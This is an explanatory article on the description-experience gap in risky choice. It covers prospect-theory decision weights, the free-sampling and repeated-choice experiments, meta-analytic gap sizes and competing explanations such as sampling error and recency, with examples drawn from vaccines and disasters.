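# The description–experience gap and public response to rare catastrophic risks

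## Learning about a risk from description and from experience

The description–experience gap is a difference in how people treat a rare event depending on whether they learned about it from a description or from experience. The usual example is a childhood vaccine. In the early 2000s, an American parent who looked up DTaP, the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough), would read that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure afterwards. The doctor could read the same number, but also remembered giving the injection, perhaps thousands of times, to children who nearly all had no serious reaction. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) gives this difference in experience as one reason why doctors and patients can disagree about a vaccine when neither has the facts wrong. At 1 in 14,000, a doctor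 who has given 5,000 injections has about a 70% chance of never having had a seizure follow one.

People who learn about a rare event from a stated probability tend to choose as if it were more likely than it is, while people who learn about it by experiencing outcomes one at a time tend to choose as if it were less likely. The psychologist Ido Erev, one of the 2004 team, sums up the latter attitude as "it won't happen to me" in *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems*.

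The vaccine story is only an illustration, because Hertwig and his co-authors did not measure what any doctor or parent decided. Parents and doctors also differ in what they have at stake, not just in their source of information, since a parent is concerned with one child and a doctor with a whole practice. The number is also out of date. *DTaP (Diphtheria, Tetanus, Pertussis) Vaccine VIS*, the current leaflet from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, lists seizures among the reactions that happen "much less often" than soreness or fever, so a parent who reads it today gets a description of the risk without a probability.

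### Description, experience and rare events

Description is information about a risk that someone else has put into words, numbers or pictures. Experience is information that a person gains by living through or sampling a risk's outcomes one at a time, including the times when nothing happens. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) gives reading about a medicine's side effects as an example of description and testing an unfinished piece of software as an example of experience. In principle, a person can learn the same thing either way and so make the same decision, which is why the difference in choices needs explaining.

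Whoever describes a risk decides what to include. A description can also cover things that nobody has ever experienced, as Hertwig, Hogarth and Lejarraga (2018) point out in *Experience and description*. Direct experience has no author to make that selection, and people find their own experience immediately convincing. But it is less useful for learning from events that could have happened and didn't, because people have to imagine those instead.

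Laboratory studies usually define a rare event as one with a probability of 20% or less, a threshold that the 2004 team chose and admitted was somewhat arbitrary. People would not ordinarily call a one-in-five chance rare, and a seizure after DTaP vaccination is 2,800 times less likely than that. Applying laboratory results to vaccines, let alone to volcanoes or pandemics, therefore requires assuming that they hold at much lower probabilities.

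### How much a stated probability counts

To say that an event gets too much or too little weight, one needs a standard, and the standard here is expected value. Multiply each possible outcome by its probability and add up the products:

EV = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

Suppose people can either lose 3 points for certain or take a gamble with a 10% chance of losing 32 points and a 90% chance of losing nothing. The gamble has an expected value of 0.10 × −32 = −3.2, slightly worse than the sure loss. Most people who read a description of this choice accept the sure loss, but most who learn about it by sampling the outcomes take the gamble.

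A decision weight is the influence that an outcome has on a choice. Researchers infer it from people's choices. Suppose someone would pay 5 points to escape that 10% chance of losing 32. If each point matters equally to them, they have given the loss a decision weight of at least 5/32, or about 16%. A weight above the true probability is overweighting, and a weight below it is underweighting. Neither is a belief about the probability, since the same person could correctly tell an interviewer that the chance is 10%. Retellings of the vaccine example sometimes blur this distinction. *Probabilistic Representation Differences between Decisions from Description and Decisions from Experience*, for example, says that parents "overestimate" the side effect, which is a claim about belief and needs separate evidence.

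The best-known account of choice from description is prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. It replaces probabilities with decision weights. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave the weights a formula, which for losses reads:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), with γ = 0.69

Here p is the stated probability, w(p) is the decision weight, and γ sets how much the curve bends. If γ were 1, each decision weight would equal the stated probability. With γ = 0.69 and a stated probability of 1%, the numerator is 0.01^0.69, or 0.042. The bracket in the denominator is 0.042 + 0.993 = 1.035, and raising it to the power 1/0.69 gives 1.051. Dividing gives 0.040, so a stated 1% counts as about 4%. The same steps turn a stated 10% into about 17% and a stated 50% into about 45%. The curve crosses from overweighting to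 underweighting a little below 40%.

The figure of 0.69 comes from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford. A computer showed each student a gamble next to seven sure amounts, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount. A second, more finely spaced set then narrowed down the amount that felt equal to the gamble. Tversky and Kahneman fitted the curve to each student's choices and reported the median. For gains they found 0.61, a slightly stronger bend. Overweighting small probabilities for both gains and losses would explain why the same household buys lottery tickets and insurance, which otherwise suggest opposite attitudes to risk, as Hertwig (2011) notes in *The psychology and rationality of decisions from experience*.

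The formula is weakest for very small probabilities, where people who study catastrophes would most like to use it. Tversky and Kahneman claimed a reasonably good fit only between 5% and 95%, so even the worked value for 1% lies outside that range. Their own data are inconsistent at 1%. The median student treated a 1% chance of losing $200 as equal to a sure loss of $3, and a 1% chance of losing $400 as equal to a sure loss of $14, which is 1.5% of the stake in one case and 3.5% in the other. For the DTaP seizure, the formula turns a risk of 1 in 14,000 into roughly 1 in 730, about nineteen times the actual risk, but that figure is unreliable. Tversky and Kahneman wrote that very small probabilities can be "either greatly overweighted or neglected altogether".

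### Three ways to create experience in a laboratory

A fair comparison needs two groups that face the same risk but learn about it differently. One group reads a full description of the gambles. The other uses what Hertwig and Erev (2009), in *The description–experience gap in risky choice*, call a "computerized money machine," which shows two buttons on a screen. Each button stands for a gamble whose possible outcomes and probabilities the person does not know, and pressing it draws one outcome at random. Experimenters have built three versions of this machine.

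In free sampling, people can press the buttons as many times as they like without winning or losing money. Someone trying out the gamble above might see 0, 0, 0, −32, 0. When they feel they know enough, they choose one button for a single draw with real money at stake.

In the second version, the person chooses repeatedly, often a hundred times, and gains or loses the amount that appears after each press. They see only the outcome of the button they pressed. Trying a doubtful button to learn more about it therefore means giving up a press on one that already looks good. Someone who gets the −32 early may drop that button and never discover how rarely that loss comes up.

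The third version is the same except that, after each press, the screen also shows what the other button would have paid, so people can learn about a button without pressing it. An investor who can look up how a share they decided not to buy has performed is in roughly this position. A commuter who tries a new road is in the position of the second version, because they cannot know how the old road was that morning.

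The earliest of these experiments used repeated choice, so it was unclear whether people neglected rare events because they learned from experience or because they chose many times. To separate these explanations, the 2004 team used free sampling, in which people learn from experience but make only one real choice. People still neglected rare events.

These comparisons directly establish a difference in choices. *Experience and rationality under risk* stresses that the gap originally meant this difference, and that a difference between two fitted weighting curves is a further claim. For example, if people who read a description of a gamble avoid a rare loss more often than people who sample its outcomes, the samplers may be underweighting the loss, or both groups may be overweighting it, with the readers doing so more.

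### Four states of knowledge

Outside the laboratory, people seldom divide neatly into those who learn about a risk from a description and those who learn about it from experience. In *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, Hertwig and Wulff (2021) therefore classify people by whether they have a description of a given risk, experience of it, both or neither. Their main example is the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella, and they acknowledge that they are extrapolating from choices between gambles.

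A first-time parent knows the risks of the MMR vaccine only from description. After the injection, between 2 and 16 children in every 10,000 have a seizure brought on by fever, and a parent who reads only this will probably give it too much weight. The description may also cover the harm from rubella. If unvaccinated people are exposed to rubella between the 12th and 18th weeks of pregnancy, it harms 320 to 1,800 unborn children for every 10,000 people exposed, compared with 3 to 54 if they are vaccinated. A parent who reads about both harms may overweight both, and then the side effect no longer stands out. How overweighting affects the decision therefore depends partly on which rare events are included in the description.

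A doctor who ignores the statistics and goes by her own patients learns about a vaccine's risk only from experience. If 2 in 10,000 vaccinated children have a seizure, she must give 3,466 injections to have an even chance of seeing at least one case, and 23,024 to have a 99% chance. Her own records will almost certainly make the vaccine look safer than it is.

Many people know about a risk from both description and experience. A man may know the infection rates for syphilis and also have had unprotected sex for years without catching anything. When the two sources conflict like this, people in experiments often rely more on their experience.

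When the first reports of a new infectious disease reached researchers in Wuhan, they had neither a description of the risk nor experience to learn from. They had no valid way to test or classify patients, and no tables from which to work out how the disease behaved. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight described situations like this, in which there is no sound basis for assigning a probability. People in such situations turn to analogies, such as whether the new virus is more like a common cold or more like MERS, the coronavirus that broke out in South Korea in 2015. Which analogy they choose matters a great deal. Hertwig and Wulff concede that research on the description–experience gap offers no prediction for these situations.

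A person who knows a risk only from description can later learn about it from experience, and expertise does not determine which kind of knowledge a person has. A patient starting strong opioids knows only what is in the leaflet, but after long use she knows things about the drug that the leaflet leaves out. A doctor prescribing a rare-disease treatment for the first time may have a patient who has taken it daily for years. The doctor then knows the treatment from description and the patient knows it from experience, the reverse of the vaccine example.

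### Stories, films and other people's misfortunes

Hertwig and his co-authors regard description and experience as the two ends of a continuum, although the four states separate them for convenience. Reading a warning is itself an experience, and some descriptions keep more of the original events than others. For example, a customer's review keeps more than a star rating, and a story keeps more than a statistic.

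Researchers differ on whether second-hand cases count as description or experience. Hertwig, Hogarth and Lejarraga treat what people have lived through as description once they share it as a story, a warning or testimony, and count images as description too. *Outcome uncertainty influences probability perception and risk attitudes*, however, classifies knowing people who had side effects as experience. Hertwig and Wulff leave the question open, but note that watching something happen to another person seems to involve some of the same brain processes as going through it oneself.

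Experience is vivid, and it provides a sample that includes uneventful cases. These two properties usually occur together, but not always. A film about an epidemic is vivid, but it shows the epidemic at every viewing and leaves out the decades without one. A news photograph like that of the drowned Syrian boy, which came to stand for the plight of refugees, also shows an outcome that somebody selected. Such images can stir people about as strongly as many things that happen to them. Film still belongs on the description side of the continuum, because it resembles experience in the feeling it produces but not in what it conveys about frequency. A neighbour's account of one child's seizure belongs there too. A parent who has watched fifty children on the street go through the vaccine has something much closer to experience, because the sample includes the uneventful cases.

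## What the experiments found

### A small certain loss or a rare large one

Of the six choices that Hertwig and colleagues gave people in 2004, the closest to the decision people face over a disaster is the example used earlier, a certain loss of 3 points against a 10% chance of losing 32. This is roughly an insurance decision, in which people can accept a small certain loss to avoid an unlikely one about ten times as large. Among people who read a description of the choice, 64% took the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who learned about it by sampling.

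The participants were 100 students at the Technion in Haifa. Half read descriptions of the problems, and the other half sampled freely from the options. Each student answered three of the six problems, so every percentage comes from 25 people. They received $4.50 for turning up, and each point was worth 2 cents, which made the large loss 64 cents. They played out their chosen options only after the last decision, so a lucky or unlucky result in one problem could not affect the next.

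The samplers drew a median of 15 times per problem, about seven times from each button. With so few draws, many of them never saw the rare outcome.

In the other five problems, listed here, option A always has the higher expected value, as the certain loss does in the first.

| Option A | Option B | Rare outcome | Chose A from description | Chose A from experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for certain | Winning nothing (20%) | 36% | 88% |
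| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | Winning 4 (20%) | 64% | 44% (difference not statistically significant) |
| Lose 3 for certain | 80% chance of losing 4 | Losing nothing (20%) | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | Winning 32 (10%) | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | Winning 32 (2.5%) | 64% | 12% |

In all six problems, samplers and readers differed in the direction that underweighting rare outcomes from experience would produce, by an average of 36 percentage points. Samplers chose the 80% chance of winning 4 more often than readers did, and the 10% chance of winning 32 less often. The rare outcome is winning nothing in the first gamble and winning the prize in the second, so experience did not simply make people more willing to take risks.

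The direction of the results is more reliable than their exact sizes. With 25 people in each group, a rough 95% interval for the difference in the insurance-like problem runs from 10 to 62 percentage points. The options were also so closely matched that a small difference in decision weights can produce a large difference in how many people choose each one. The gamble's expected loss was 3.2 points against a certain loss of 3, a difference worth less than half a cent. Someone who values every point equally should take the gamble if they give the 32-point loss a weight below 3/32, or 9.4%. They would therefore gamble if they treated the 10% chance as 9%, but take the certain loss if they treated it as 10%.

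The readers also did not visibly overweight the rare event in every problem. Only 48% of them chose a 10% chance of winning 32 over a certain 3, even though the gamble was worth slightly more on average. The gap in that problem arose because the samplers chose the gamble even less often.

### The two companion studies

Greg Barron and Ido Erev published the first direct comparison in 2003. People in their experiments chose repeatedly. When one button gave an 80% chance of winning 4 and the other a certain 3, 63% chose the gamble across the rounds. Only 20% had chosen it in Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 study, where people read a description.

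That striking contrast compares one study's participants with another's. Barron and Erev's own ten comparisons between description and experience were less decisive. Viúdez, Keating and Arantes (2021) count four of them as statistically significant in *The description-experience gap*. According to Wulff and colleagues, people made the choice that underweighting predicts 54% of the time from experience and 41% from description, averaged over Barron and Erev's five problems. The 2004 experiment provided better support. It reused Barron and Erev's problems but let people sample freely instead of choosing repeatedly, and the percentages in the two experience groups had a correlation of 0.93 across the problems.

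In the third early study, Elke Weber, Sharoni Shafir and Ann-Renée Blais (2004) set out to compare people with other animals, which cannot read a probability and have to learn about every risk from experience. They tested 165 people on five problems, and each person made choices both from pie charts with the probabilities marked and from free sampling. The median number of draws was 17, close to the 15 at the Technion. People behaved in some ways strikingly like the animals when they sampled, but not when they read descriptions. The team saw a parallel with earlier work by the biologist Leslie Real, who had concluded that foraging bumblebees "underperceive rare events and overperceive common events".

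Weber and her co-authors also reviewed the existing literature on choices between a certain amount and a two-outcome gamble of equal expected value. They found 226 such choices, and in every one the experimenters had described the gamble. Psychologists had therefore drawn their conclusions about attitudes to risk in this very common type of problem from description alone.

### How to score a gap

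By 2016 there were enough experiments with free sampling for Wulff and his co-authors to pool them. They obtained the original data from 27 publications and an unpublished online repeat of the 2004 study, which together covered more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. The pool does not include Weber, Shafir and Blais's data because they had not recorded the sequences of outcomes that people saw. The pooled data are public as the *Multi-publication data set on experienced-based and description-based risky choice* (2018).

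Combining results from different gambles requires a common measure, because the gap means more risk-taking in some problems and less in others. Wulff and colleagues used two such measures. The simpler one depends on whether a gamble's rare outcome is better or worse than its other outcome. If it is worse, like losing 32, underweighting it makes the gamble more attractive, so a gap exists when samplers take the gamble more often than readers. In the insurance-like problem, 72% of samplers and 36% of readers took the gamble, a gap of 36 percentage points. If the rare outcome is better, like losing nothing when there is an 80% chance of losing 4, a gap exists when samplers take the gamble less often than readers.

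The second measure uses prospect theory. The researcher uses the formula with Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 values to work out which option it favours in each problem, then counts how many choices agree. Since the formula overweights rare events, a gap exists when fewer choices agree with it from experience than from description. The two measures make the same prediction for only 67% of the choices from experience.

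The average gap was 9.7 percentage points on the simple measure and 13.4 on the prospect-theory measure. The expected difference appeared in 21 of 33 data sets on the first measure and 29 of 35 on the second. Wulff and colleagues found slight signs that studies without a gap were missing from the published record, but correcting for this did not change the result. Paying people according to their choices had no detectable effect on the gap, but the gap shrank with practice over the course of a session.

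The effect is real but much smaller than the 36 points found in 2004. Most of that gap comes from differences in the gambles people were offered.

### Why a safe alternative matters

The gap is much larger when people choose between a gamble and a certain outcome than when they choose between two gambles. Hertwig and Wulff put the averages at 18.7 and 7 percentage points, respectively. The original article has slightly different figures, which depend on the measure. With a safe option, the gap is about 20 points on both measures. Between two gambles, it is 7.5 points on the prospect-theory measure but only 2.1 on the simple one, which is not clearly different from zero.

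The overall average is pulled down because only 28% of the pooled choices offered a safe option. Most of the studies used problems with a safe option, but two large studies designed to measure weighting curves supplied more than half of the choices between two gambles.

The pattern has at least two possible explanations. Viúdez and colleagues suggest that certainty differs in kind from even a 99% chance, so a problem that contains it produces a different phenomenon. Wulff and colleagues propose that if both gambles contain an unlikely outcome, people may underweight both, and the two effects cancel. In the 2004 problem with no significant gap, for example, someone who neglected the 20% chance of winning 4 would probably also neglect the 25% chance of winning 3. In 40% of the choices between two gambles, people would pick the same option whether they overweighted or underweighted the rare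 event, so those choices could not have revealed a gap. This was true of only 13% of the choices that included a safe option.

The cancelling explanation has better support. If the gap required one option to be certain, a choice between a 2.5% chance of winning 32 and a 25% chance of winning 3 should have produced little gap, but it produced one of 52 points. The second win is ten times as likely as the first, so the effects of neglecting both do not cancel out. The pooled data also support this explanation, though more weakly. In choices between two gambles, the gap on the simple measure was 6.7 points when the rarest outcome had a probability below 15%, and slightly negative when it was more common.

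This matters for disasters because few precautions offer certainty. A household that fully insures its home exchanges a rare large loss for a certain small one, but a town that builds a sea wall pays for the wall and can still flood. The town is choosing between two gambles that each carry a small risk of disaster, and the experiments give much less reason to expect a large gap in such choices.

With a safe option available, the gap was also larger for rarer outcomes, at 23.5 points when the rare outcome had a probability below 15% and 17.1 points when it was more common. The data give little reason to extend that trend to probabilities of one in a thousand or one in a million. For probabilities of 5% and below, Hertwig and Wulff report an average gap of 13.3 points over both kinds of problem, while Wulff and colleagues had found 13.8 for everything below 15%. The comparison is rough because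 the mix of problems may differ between those two ranges, but it gives no sign that the gap keeps growing as events become rarer.

### When every press has consequences

In free sampling, unlike in repeated choice, people can see a loss without suffering it. Viúdez and colleagues reviewed 31 publications with 5,009 participants, covering both kinds of study but concentrating on repeated choice. They measured the gap in standard deviations, which allows comparisons across experiments with different scales. The gap was 0.58 standard deviations for repeated choice and 0.35 for free sampling.

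They had expected this because they thought real consequences affect behaviour more strongly than observation alone. But the two sets of experiments also used different gambles. In the repeated-choice studies, 246 of the 264 comparisons had a safe option, which enlarges the gap whether or not the presses have consequences. Wulff and colleagues had met the same difficulty in a smaller collection of repeated-choice studies, where the gap was 21.4 points, compared with 9.7 in free sampling. When they looked only at gambles with a safe option and a rare outcome with a probability below 15%, the gap was 27.6 points in repeated choice and 23.5 in free sampling. Experiencing the consequences may add something, but most of the difference between the two methods seems to come from the choice of gambles.

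Again as predicted, people in repeated-choice studies chose options with a rare good outcome less often than people who read descriptions of the options, by 0.56 standard deviations, and options with a rare bad outcome more often, by 0.60. The gap was again larger for rarer outcomes. The line that Viúdez and colleagues fitted puts it at about 0.76 when the rare outcome has a probability of 2.5% and about 0.51 when the probability is 20%.

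The gap was 0.64 when experimenters stated probabilities and 0.30 when they used another format, such as frequencies ("2 tickets in 10") or pie charts. Only 20 comparisons used another format, so this is weak evidence at best. If the difference is real, part of the apparent gap between description and experience comes from describing risks as percentages rather than in a clearer format.

These averages are less precise than they look. Viúdez and colleagues treated each problem as a separate result, although the same people had often answered several. In most analyses they also ignored the sign of the difference, so differences in the wrong direction counted towards the gap and chance variation could only raise the average. Ignoring the sign probably mattered little for repeated choice, where the results that kept it were about as large, but its effect is harder to judge for free sampling.

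The size of the gap varies widely between experiments. Among the repeated-choice studies that Wulff and colleagues collected, the largest gap was 39 points and the smallest was 2 points in the opposite direction. Adrian Camilleri and Ben Newell reported both.

### What people were choosing between

The stakes in these experiments were small. In the 2004 study, the most anyone could lose on a single choice was 64 cents. In 2008, Robin Hau and colleagues raised the stakes tenfold. People then made a median of 33 draws instead of 11, evidently because they cared more, but a gap of 13 points remained. Even these stakes were modest, and nobody can run the experiment with ruinous losses. Of the choices from experience that Wulff and colleagues pooled, 29% involved only losses and 59% only gains. Most of the participants in the studies that Viúdez and colleagues reviewed were undergraduates.

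The rare outcomes in the 2004 problems had probabilities of 2.5%, 10% or 20%. Later experimenters have mostly stayed near that range because participants would seldom see rarer outcomes. Someone sampling a 2.5% event needs 28 draws for an even chance of seeing it once, which is already more than most people are willing to make. If the probability were one in 10,000, almost no one would see the event at all.

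Each press was also an independent draw from a gamble that stayed the same throughout, so a person who drew −32 could press again and still have a 10% chance of drawing it. The 2018 meta-analysis included only studies that had this property and whose participants started with no information about the gambles. Outside the laboratory, a risk can change while people are learning about it, and some losses leave nobody able to take the risk again. Olschewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Future of Decisions From Experience*, say the tasks are simple because they were originally meant for comparison with described gambles.

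*Information asymmetry in decision from description versus decision from experience* objects that readers and samplers differ in what they know as well as in how they learned it. A reader knows that a loss of 32 is possible and that nothing worse is, but a sampler who has seen seven zeros knows neither. Most people who have never been through a flood or an epidemic have at least heard of one, so they differ somewhat from the sampler, who has had no warning that a loss is possible.

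## Why rare events lose weight when they are experienced

Researchers have four main explanations for the gap. People may see too few outcomes to encounter the rare one. They may give too much weight to the latest outcomes, or rely on a handful of remembered cases even when they have seen hundreds. They may also weight the same probability differently when they learn it from experience rather than from a description. All four explanations could be true at once, but they call for different remedies. More data would help people who have seen too few outcomes, but would do much less for people who remember only a few of the outcomes they have seen.

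### Too few draws

If an event has probability p, the chance that a single draw misses it is 1 − p. The draws are independent, so the chance of missing it n times in a row is:

(1 − p)^n

Samplers in the 2004 experiment drew about seven times from each button. Someone who draws seven times has a 48% chance (0.9^7) of never seeing a 10% event and an 84% chance (0.975^7) of never seeing a 2.5% event. In the problem with a 10% chance of winning 32, Hertwig and colleagues found that 18 of the 25 samplers never saw the win. If everyone had drawn exactly seven times, about 12 should have missed it. People who drew fewer times were more likely to miss it, and with only 25 people, luck may explain the rest of the difference.

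Even people who see the event can see it less often than expected. Suppose 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble in which the event has a 10% chance, so the expected number of sightings is two per person. About 285 people will see it exactly twice, 323 will see it more often, and 392 will see it once or not at all. More people therefore see the event too seldom than too often. Sampling is still unbiased, because those who see the event four or five times make up for those who never do, which keeps the average at two.

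The imbalance is much worse with short samples and rarer events. When people draw seven times from a gamble with a 2.5% event, 84% never see the event. The other 16% see it at least once, which makes its probability look like at least 14%, almost six times the true figure. The average of everyone's observed frequencies is still 2.5%. But an experimenter who reports the percentage of people who chose the gamble counts each person equally, and most people never saw the event.

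Across the six problems in the 2004 study, 78% of samplers saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. Their samples made a large difference to their choices. When the rare outcome was good, 23% of those who had seen it less often than expected chose the option that offered it, compared with 58% of the others. In the insurance-like problem, all 12 students who had seen the 32-point loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with six of the 13 (46%) who had seen it at least as often as expected. The 46% is not far from the 36% of readers who gambled, though 13 people are too few for a reliable comparison.

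Hertwig and his co-authors suggest that short-term memory limits how long people search, since seven draws is close to the number of items it is often said to hold. Stopping early also makes the decision feel easier, because small samples exaggerate the difference between two options. The literature reviewed in *Experience and rationality under risk* calls this the amplification effect. In the insurance-like problem, the options are worth nearly the same, −3 and −3.2 points. But the gamble looks clearly better after seven draws without a loss, when its average is 0, and clearly worse after seven draws with one loss, when its average is about −4.6.

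### Recent outcomes count for more

A person who samples one outcome at a time has to keep some running impression of each button and adjust it after every draw. A simple rule for doing this is:

new value = (1 − φ) × old value + φ × latest outcome

Here φ (phi) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much one outcome changes a person's impression of the gamble. Suppose φ = 0.2 and someone has drawn from the insurance-like gamble for a long time without a loss, so they value it at close to 0. Then they draw −32. The new value is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × −32 = −6.4, twice as bad as the gamble really is. If the next four draws are safe, the value recovers to −5.1, −4.1, −3.3 and −2.6. By then the gamble looks better than a certain loss of 3, and it keeps looking better until the next loss.

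Over a long series these values average −3.2, which is correct. But at any given moment, the gamble looks better than that to about 60% of the people who follow the rule. For an event with a probability of 2.5%, the figure is about three-quarters. So most people underweight the rare event most of the time, and those who have just seen it overweight it. If people respond to real disasters the same way, their demand for protection should jump after each one and then fade.

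A long record does not solve this problem. With φ = 0.2, an outcome from 20 draws ago makes up only about 0.2% of the running impression. Even after hundreds of draws, that impression varies about as much as a simple average of nine.

The evidence for recency in free sampling is less solid than the arithmetic. Hertwig and colleagues split each student's draws into an earlier and a later half. The earlier half predicted 59% of final choices and the later half 75%. But Wulff and colleagues found recency in the pooled data only when people could decide when to stop. Someone who keeps drawing until one button looks clearly better will often stop just after a run of draws in its favour. Those last draws will then favour the chosen button even if the person gave every draw equal weight.

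### A few remembered cases

Ido Erev and several co-authors have argued that people rely on small samples even after long experience, because they base their choices on the few past outcomes that come to mind. In the simplest version, a person recalls a fixed number of outcomes at random and picks the option with the better average. Mason, Ludvig and colleagues (2023), in *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, found that a sample of three best explained their participants' choices. The formula for missing an event still applies, but n is now the number of outcomes recalled, not the number seen. Someone who recalls three outcomes will miss a 10% event 0.9^3 = 73% of the time, whether they have seen 30 outcomes or 3,000.

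To test this, Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, reanalyzed data from Barron and Erev's 2003 experiment, in which people chose 400 times. They kept only the participants who had seen the rare outcome roughly as often as its probability implied, which was about half of them. In four of the six problems, choices barely changed. In the other two, these participants chose the option with the higher expected value significantly more often, but still less than half the time.

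That reanalysis could not rule out the "hot stove" effect, in which people drop an option after an early bad result. Barron and Ursino therefore ran a new experiment with 24 Technion students, who saw the payoffs of both buttons after every choice. One button always lost 3 points. The other had a 15% chance of losing 20, so the average loss was the same. Everyone saw the same sequence of 100 rounds, in which the large loss came up exactly 15 times. The students chose the riskier button 74% of the time.

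The order of the losses complicates this result, because 10 of the 15 fell in the first 50 rounds. In the second half the gamble lost only 2 points a round on average, so the students' 80% preference for it there could have been good judgment. The first half is better evidence, because the gamble then lost 4 points a round on average, and the two reported percentages imply that the students still chose it about 68% of the time.

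From round 51 onwards, Barron and Ursino also asked the students how likely the large loss was on the next round. The average answer was 27%, although the loss had come up in only about 16% of the rounds so far. Fifteen of the 24 overestimated the probability of the loss yet underweighted it. Christoph Ungemach, Nick Chater and Neil Stewart had found in 2009 that people who had to sample a representative set of outcomes judged their frequency accurately, so the overestimation may not be general. Neither result fits the idea that people neglect a rare event because they underestimate its probability. Barron and Ursino had no clear explanation for the mismatch. Asking about the loss may bring it to mind in a way that choosing between two buttons does not.

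People also respond to a rare event in a way that the updating rule cannot reproduce. Under the rule, a loss should deter people most on the next round and less on each later round. In 2015, Ori Plonsky, Kinneret Teodorescu and Erev described a different pattern, which they called the wavy recency effect. The influence of the rare event falls for a few rounds, rises to a peak about 12 to 15 rounds after the event, and then fades.

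Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, found the wave pattern again in an online experiment. In one task, people chose 100 times between nothing and a gamble that usually won 1 point but had a 10% chance of losing 10. They took the gamble 71% of the time, even though it lost points on average, and were most willing to take it three rounds after a loss. People who had just played safe switched to the gamble on the next round 58% of the time after seeing it lose 10, compared with 48% after seeing it win.

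The proposed explanation is that people look for patterns, so they rely only on earlier rounds that resemble the current one. There may be few of these even in a long record. Just after a loss, for example, people would consider only the rounds that followed earlier losses. Because losses are rare, there are few such rounds, and most of them were safe. In these experiments there was no pattern to find, so looking for one only reduced the amount of experience that people used.

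### Sampling error plus prospect theory

The remaining explanation is that people weight probabilities differently when they learn them from experience, even if they estimate them correctly. Prospect theory's weighting function, which overweights small probabilities, would then have to underweight them in decisions from experience. Hertwig and colleagues ended their 2004 article by calling for two separate theories of risky choice, one for description and one for experience.

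Craig Fox and Liat Hadar replied in 2006 that one theory was enough. They proposed that people judge a probability from what they have seen and then apply the usual prospect-theory curve to that judgment. As Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2022) recount in *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, Fox and Hadar took the 2004 data and replaced the true probabilities with the frequencies each person had experienced. The usual curve then explained the overall pattern of choices well. People's stated probabilities also tracked the experienced frequencies, with a correlation of 0.97.

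Their argument works with the formula given earlier. Someone who draws seven times from the insurance-like gamble and sees no loss gives the loss no weight. Someone who sees it once has experienced a frequency of 14%, which the curve turns into a decision weight of about 21%. Both people use the same curve, which overweights every small probability they have observed. Many people in the group still take the gamble, because nearly half the group has not seen the loss.

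Averaging the choices of such a group can also create a gap by itself. *Experience and rationality under risk* gives the example of people who each draw five times from a gamble with a 10% event. Suppose half see the event once and the other half never see it. They experience frequencies of 20% and 0%, which average to the correct 10%. With the loss curve, a probability of 20% has a weight of about 26%, so the average weight in the group is 13%. Readers told the true probability would give the event a weight of 17%. The samplers appear to weight the event less than the readers do, although everyone has the same attitude to risk and the group as a whole has seen the right frequency.

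### When everyone sees the true frequencies

If Fox and Hadar are right, the gap should disappear when the outcomes people sample match the true probabilities. In 2009, Ungemach, Chater and Stewart had people draw 40 times from each button and made the outcomes representative. Robin Hau and colleagues had required 100 draws in 2008. Such experiments usually find a smaller gap, but still find one, and Wulff and colleagues reached the same conclusion from the pooled data. The two groups disagree about the form of the remaining gap. Ungemach's group estimated a curve that underweighted rare events, while Hau's group found that the weights roughly equalled the probabilities.

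Tim Rakow, Kali Demes and Ben Newell reported in 2008 that the underweighting of rare events disappeared when people watched a series of outcomes without choosing which button to sample. This suggests that choosing what to sample contributes to the effect, or at least that seeing outcomes one at a time is not enough to produce it.

Participants in the 40-draw and 100-draw experiments could not know that their samples were accurate, so they might reasonably have discounted them. Barron and Ursino addressed this in an experiment with 121 students. One group read a description of two gambles. The other drew balls from two virtual boxes, each holding 100, until both were empty. These students could keep a tally, and most did. They then chose a box from which to draw one ball for money once it had been refilled.

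Each student had first made 13 choices that identified two gambles they found about equally attractive, so that differences in taste would not affect the comparison. For example, a student might have been indifferent between a 10% chance of winning $40 and a 90% chance of some smaller sum. Among students who read a description of the pair, 56% chose the gamble with the rare prize, compared with 38% of those who had emptied the boxes. This is good evidence that sampling error is not the only cause. However, the experimenters had used descriptions to find the point of indifference, so only students in the experience group changed formats, which might have shifted their choices.

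The result also doesn't show whether the students gave the rare prize less weight than its probability or only less weight than readers did. *Experience and rationality under risk* addressed that question with 89 students in Rotterdam. The experimenters first measured how much each student valued different amounts of money, so they could separate this from how the student weighted probabilities. Students in one group then read what was in each urn, and those in the other drew all 20 balls one by one.

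The students who drew the balls overweighted rare outcomes less than the readers did, but there was no convincing evidence that they underweighted probabilities of 5% or 10%. About 23% of them had a weighting curve that bent the opposite way from prospect theory's, compared with 9% of readers, but the shape prospect theory predicts was still the most common in both groups.

Cubitt and colleagues tried to separate the possible causes in one experiment with 198 people in Nottingham and decks of 40 cards. Some people read the percentages. Others turned over every card, knew they had seen the whole deck, and had a record of the cards on the screen when they chose. To test the effect of memory, the experimenters removed the record. To test the effect of ambiguity (uncertainty about the probabilities themselves), they kept the record but did not tell people that the 40 cards were the whole deck.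 To test sampling error, they let people turn over only 18 cards.

Overall, choices consistent with overweighting rare outcomes were 9.4 percentage points less common among people who had turned over cards than among those who had read descriptions, close to the 9.7-point gap in the 2018 meta-analysis. Of the individual causes, only seeing the rare card too seldom had a statistically significant effect. People who had seen the entire deck generally overweighted rare outcomes, as the readers did.

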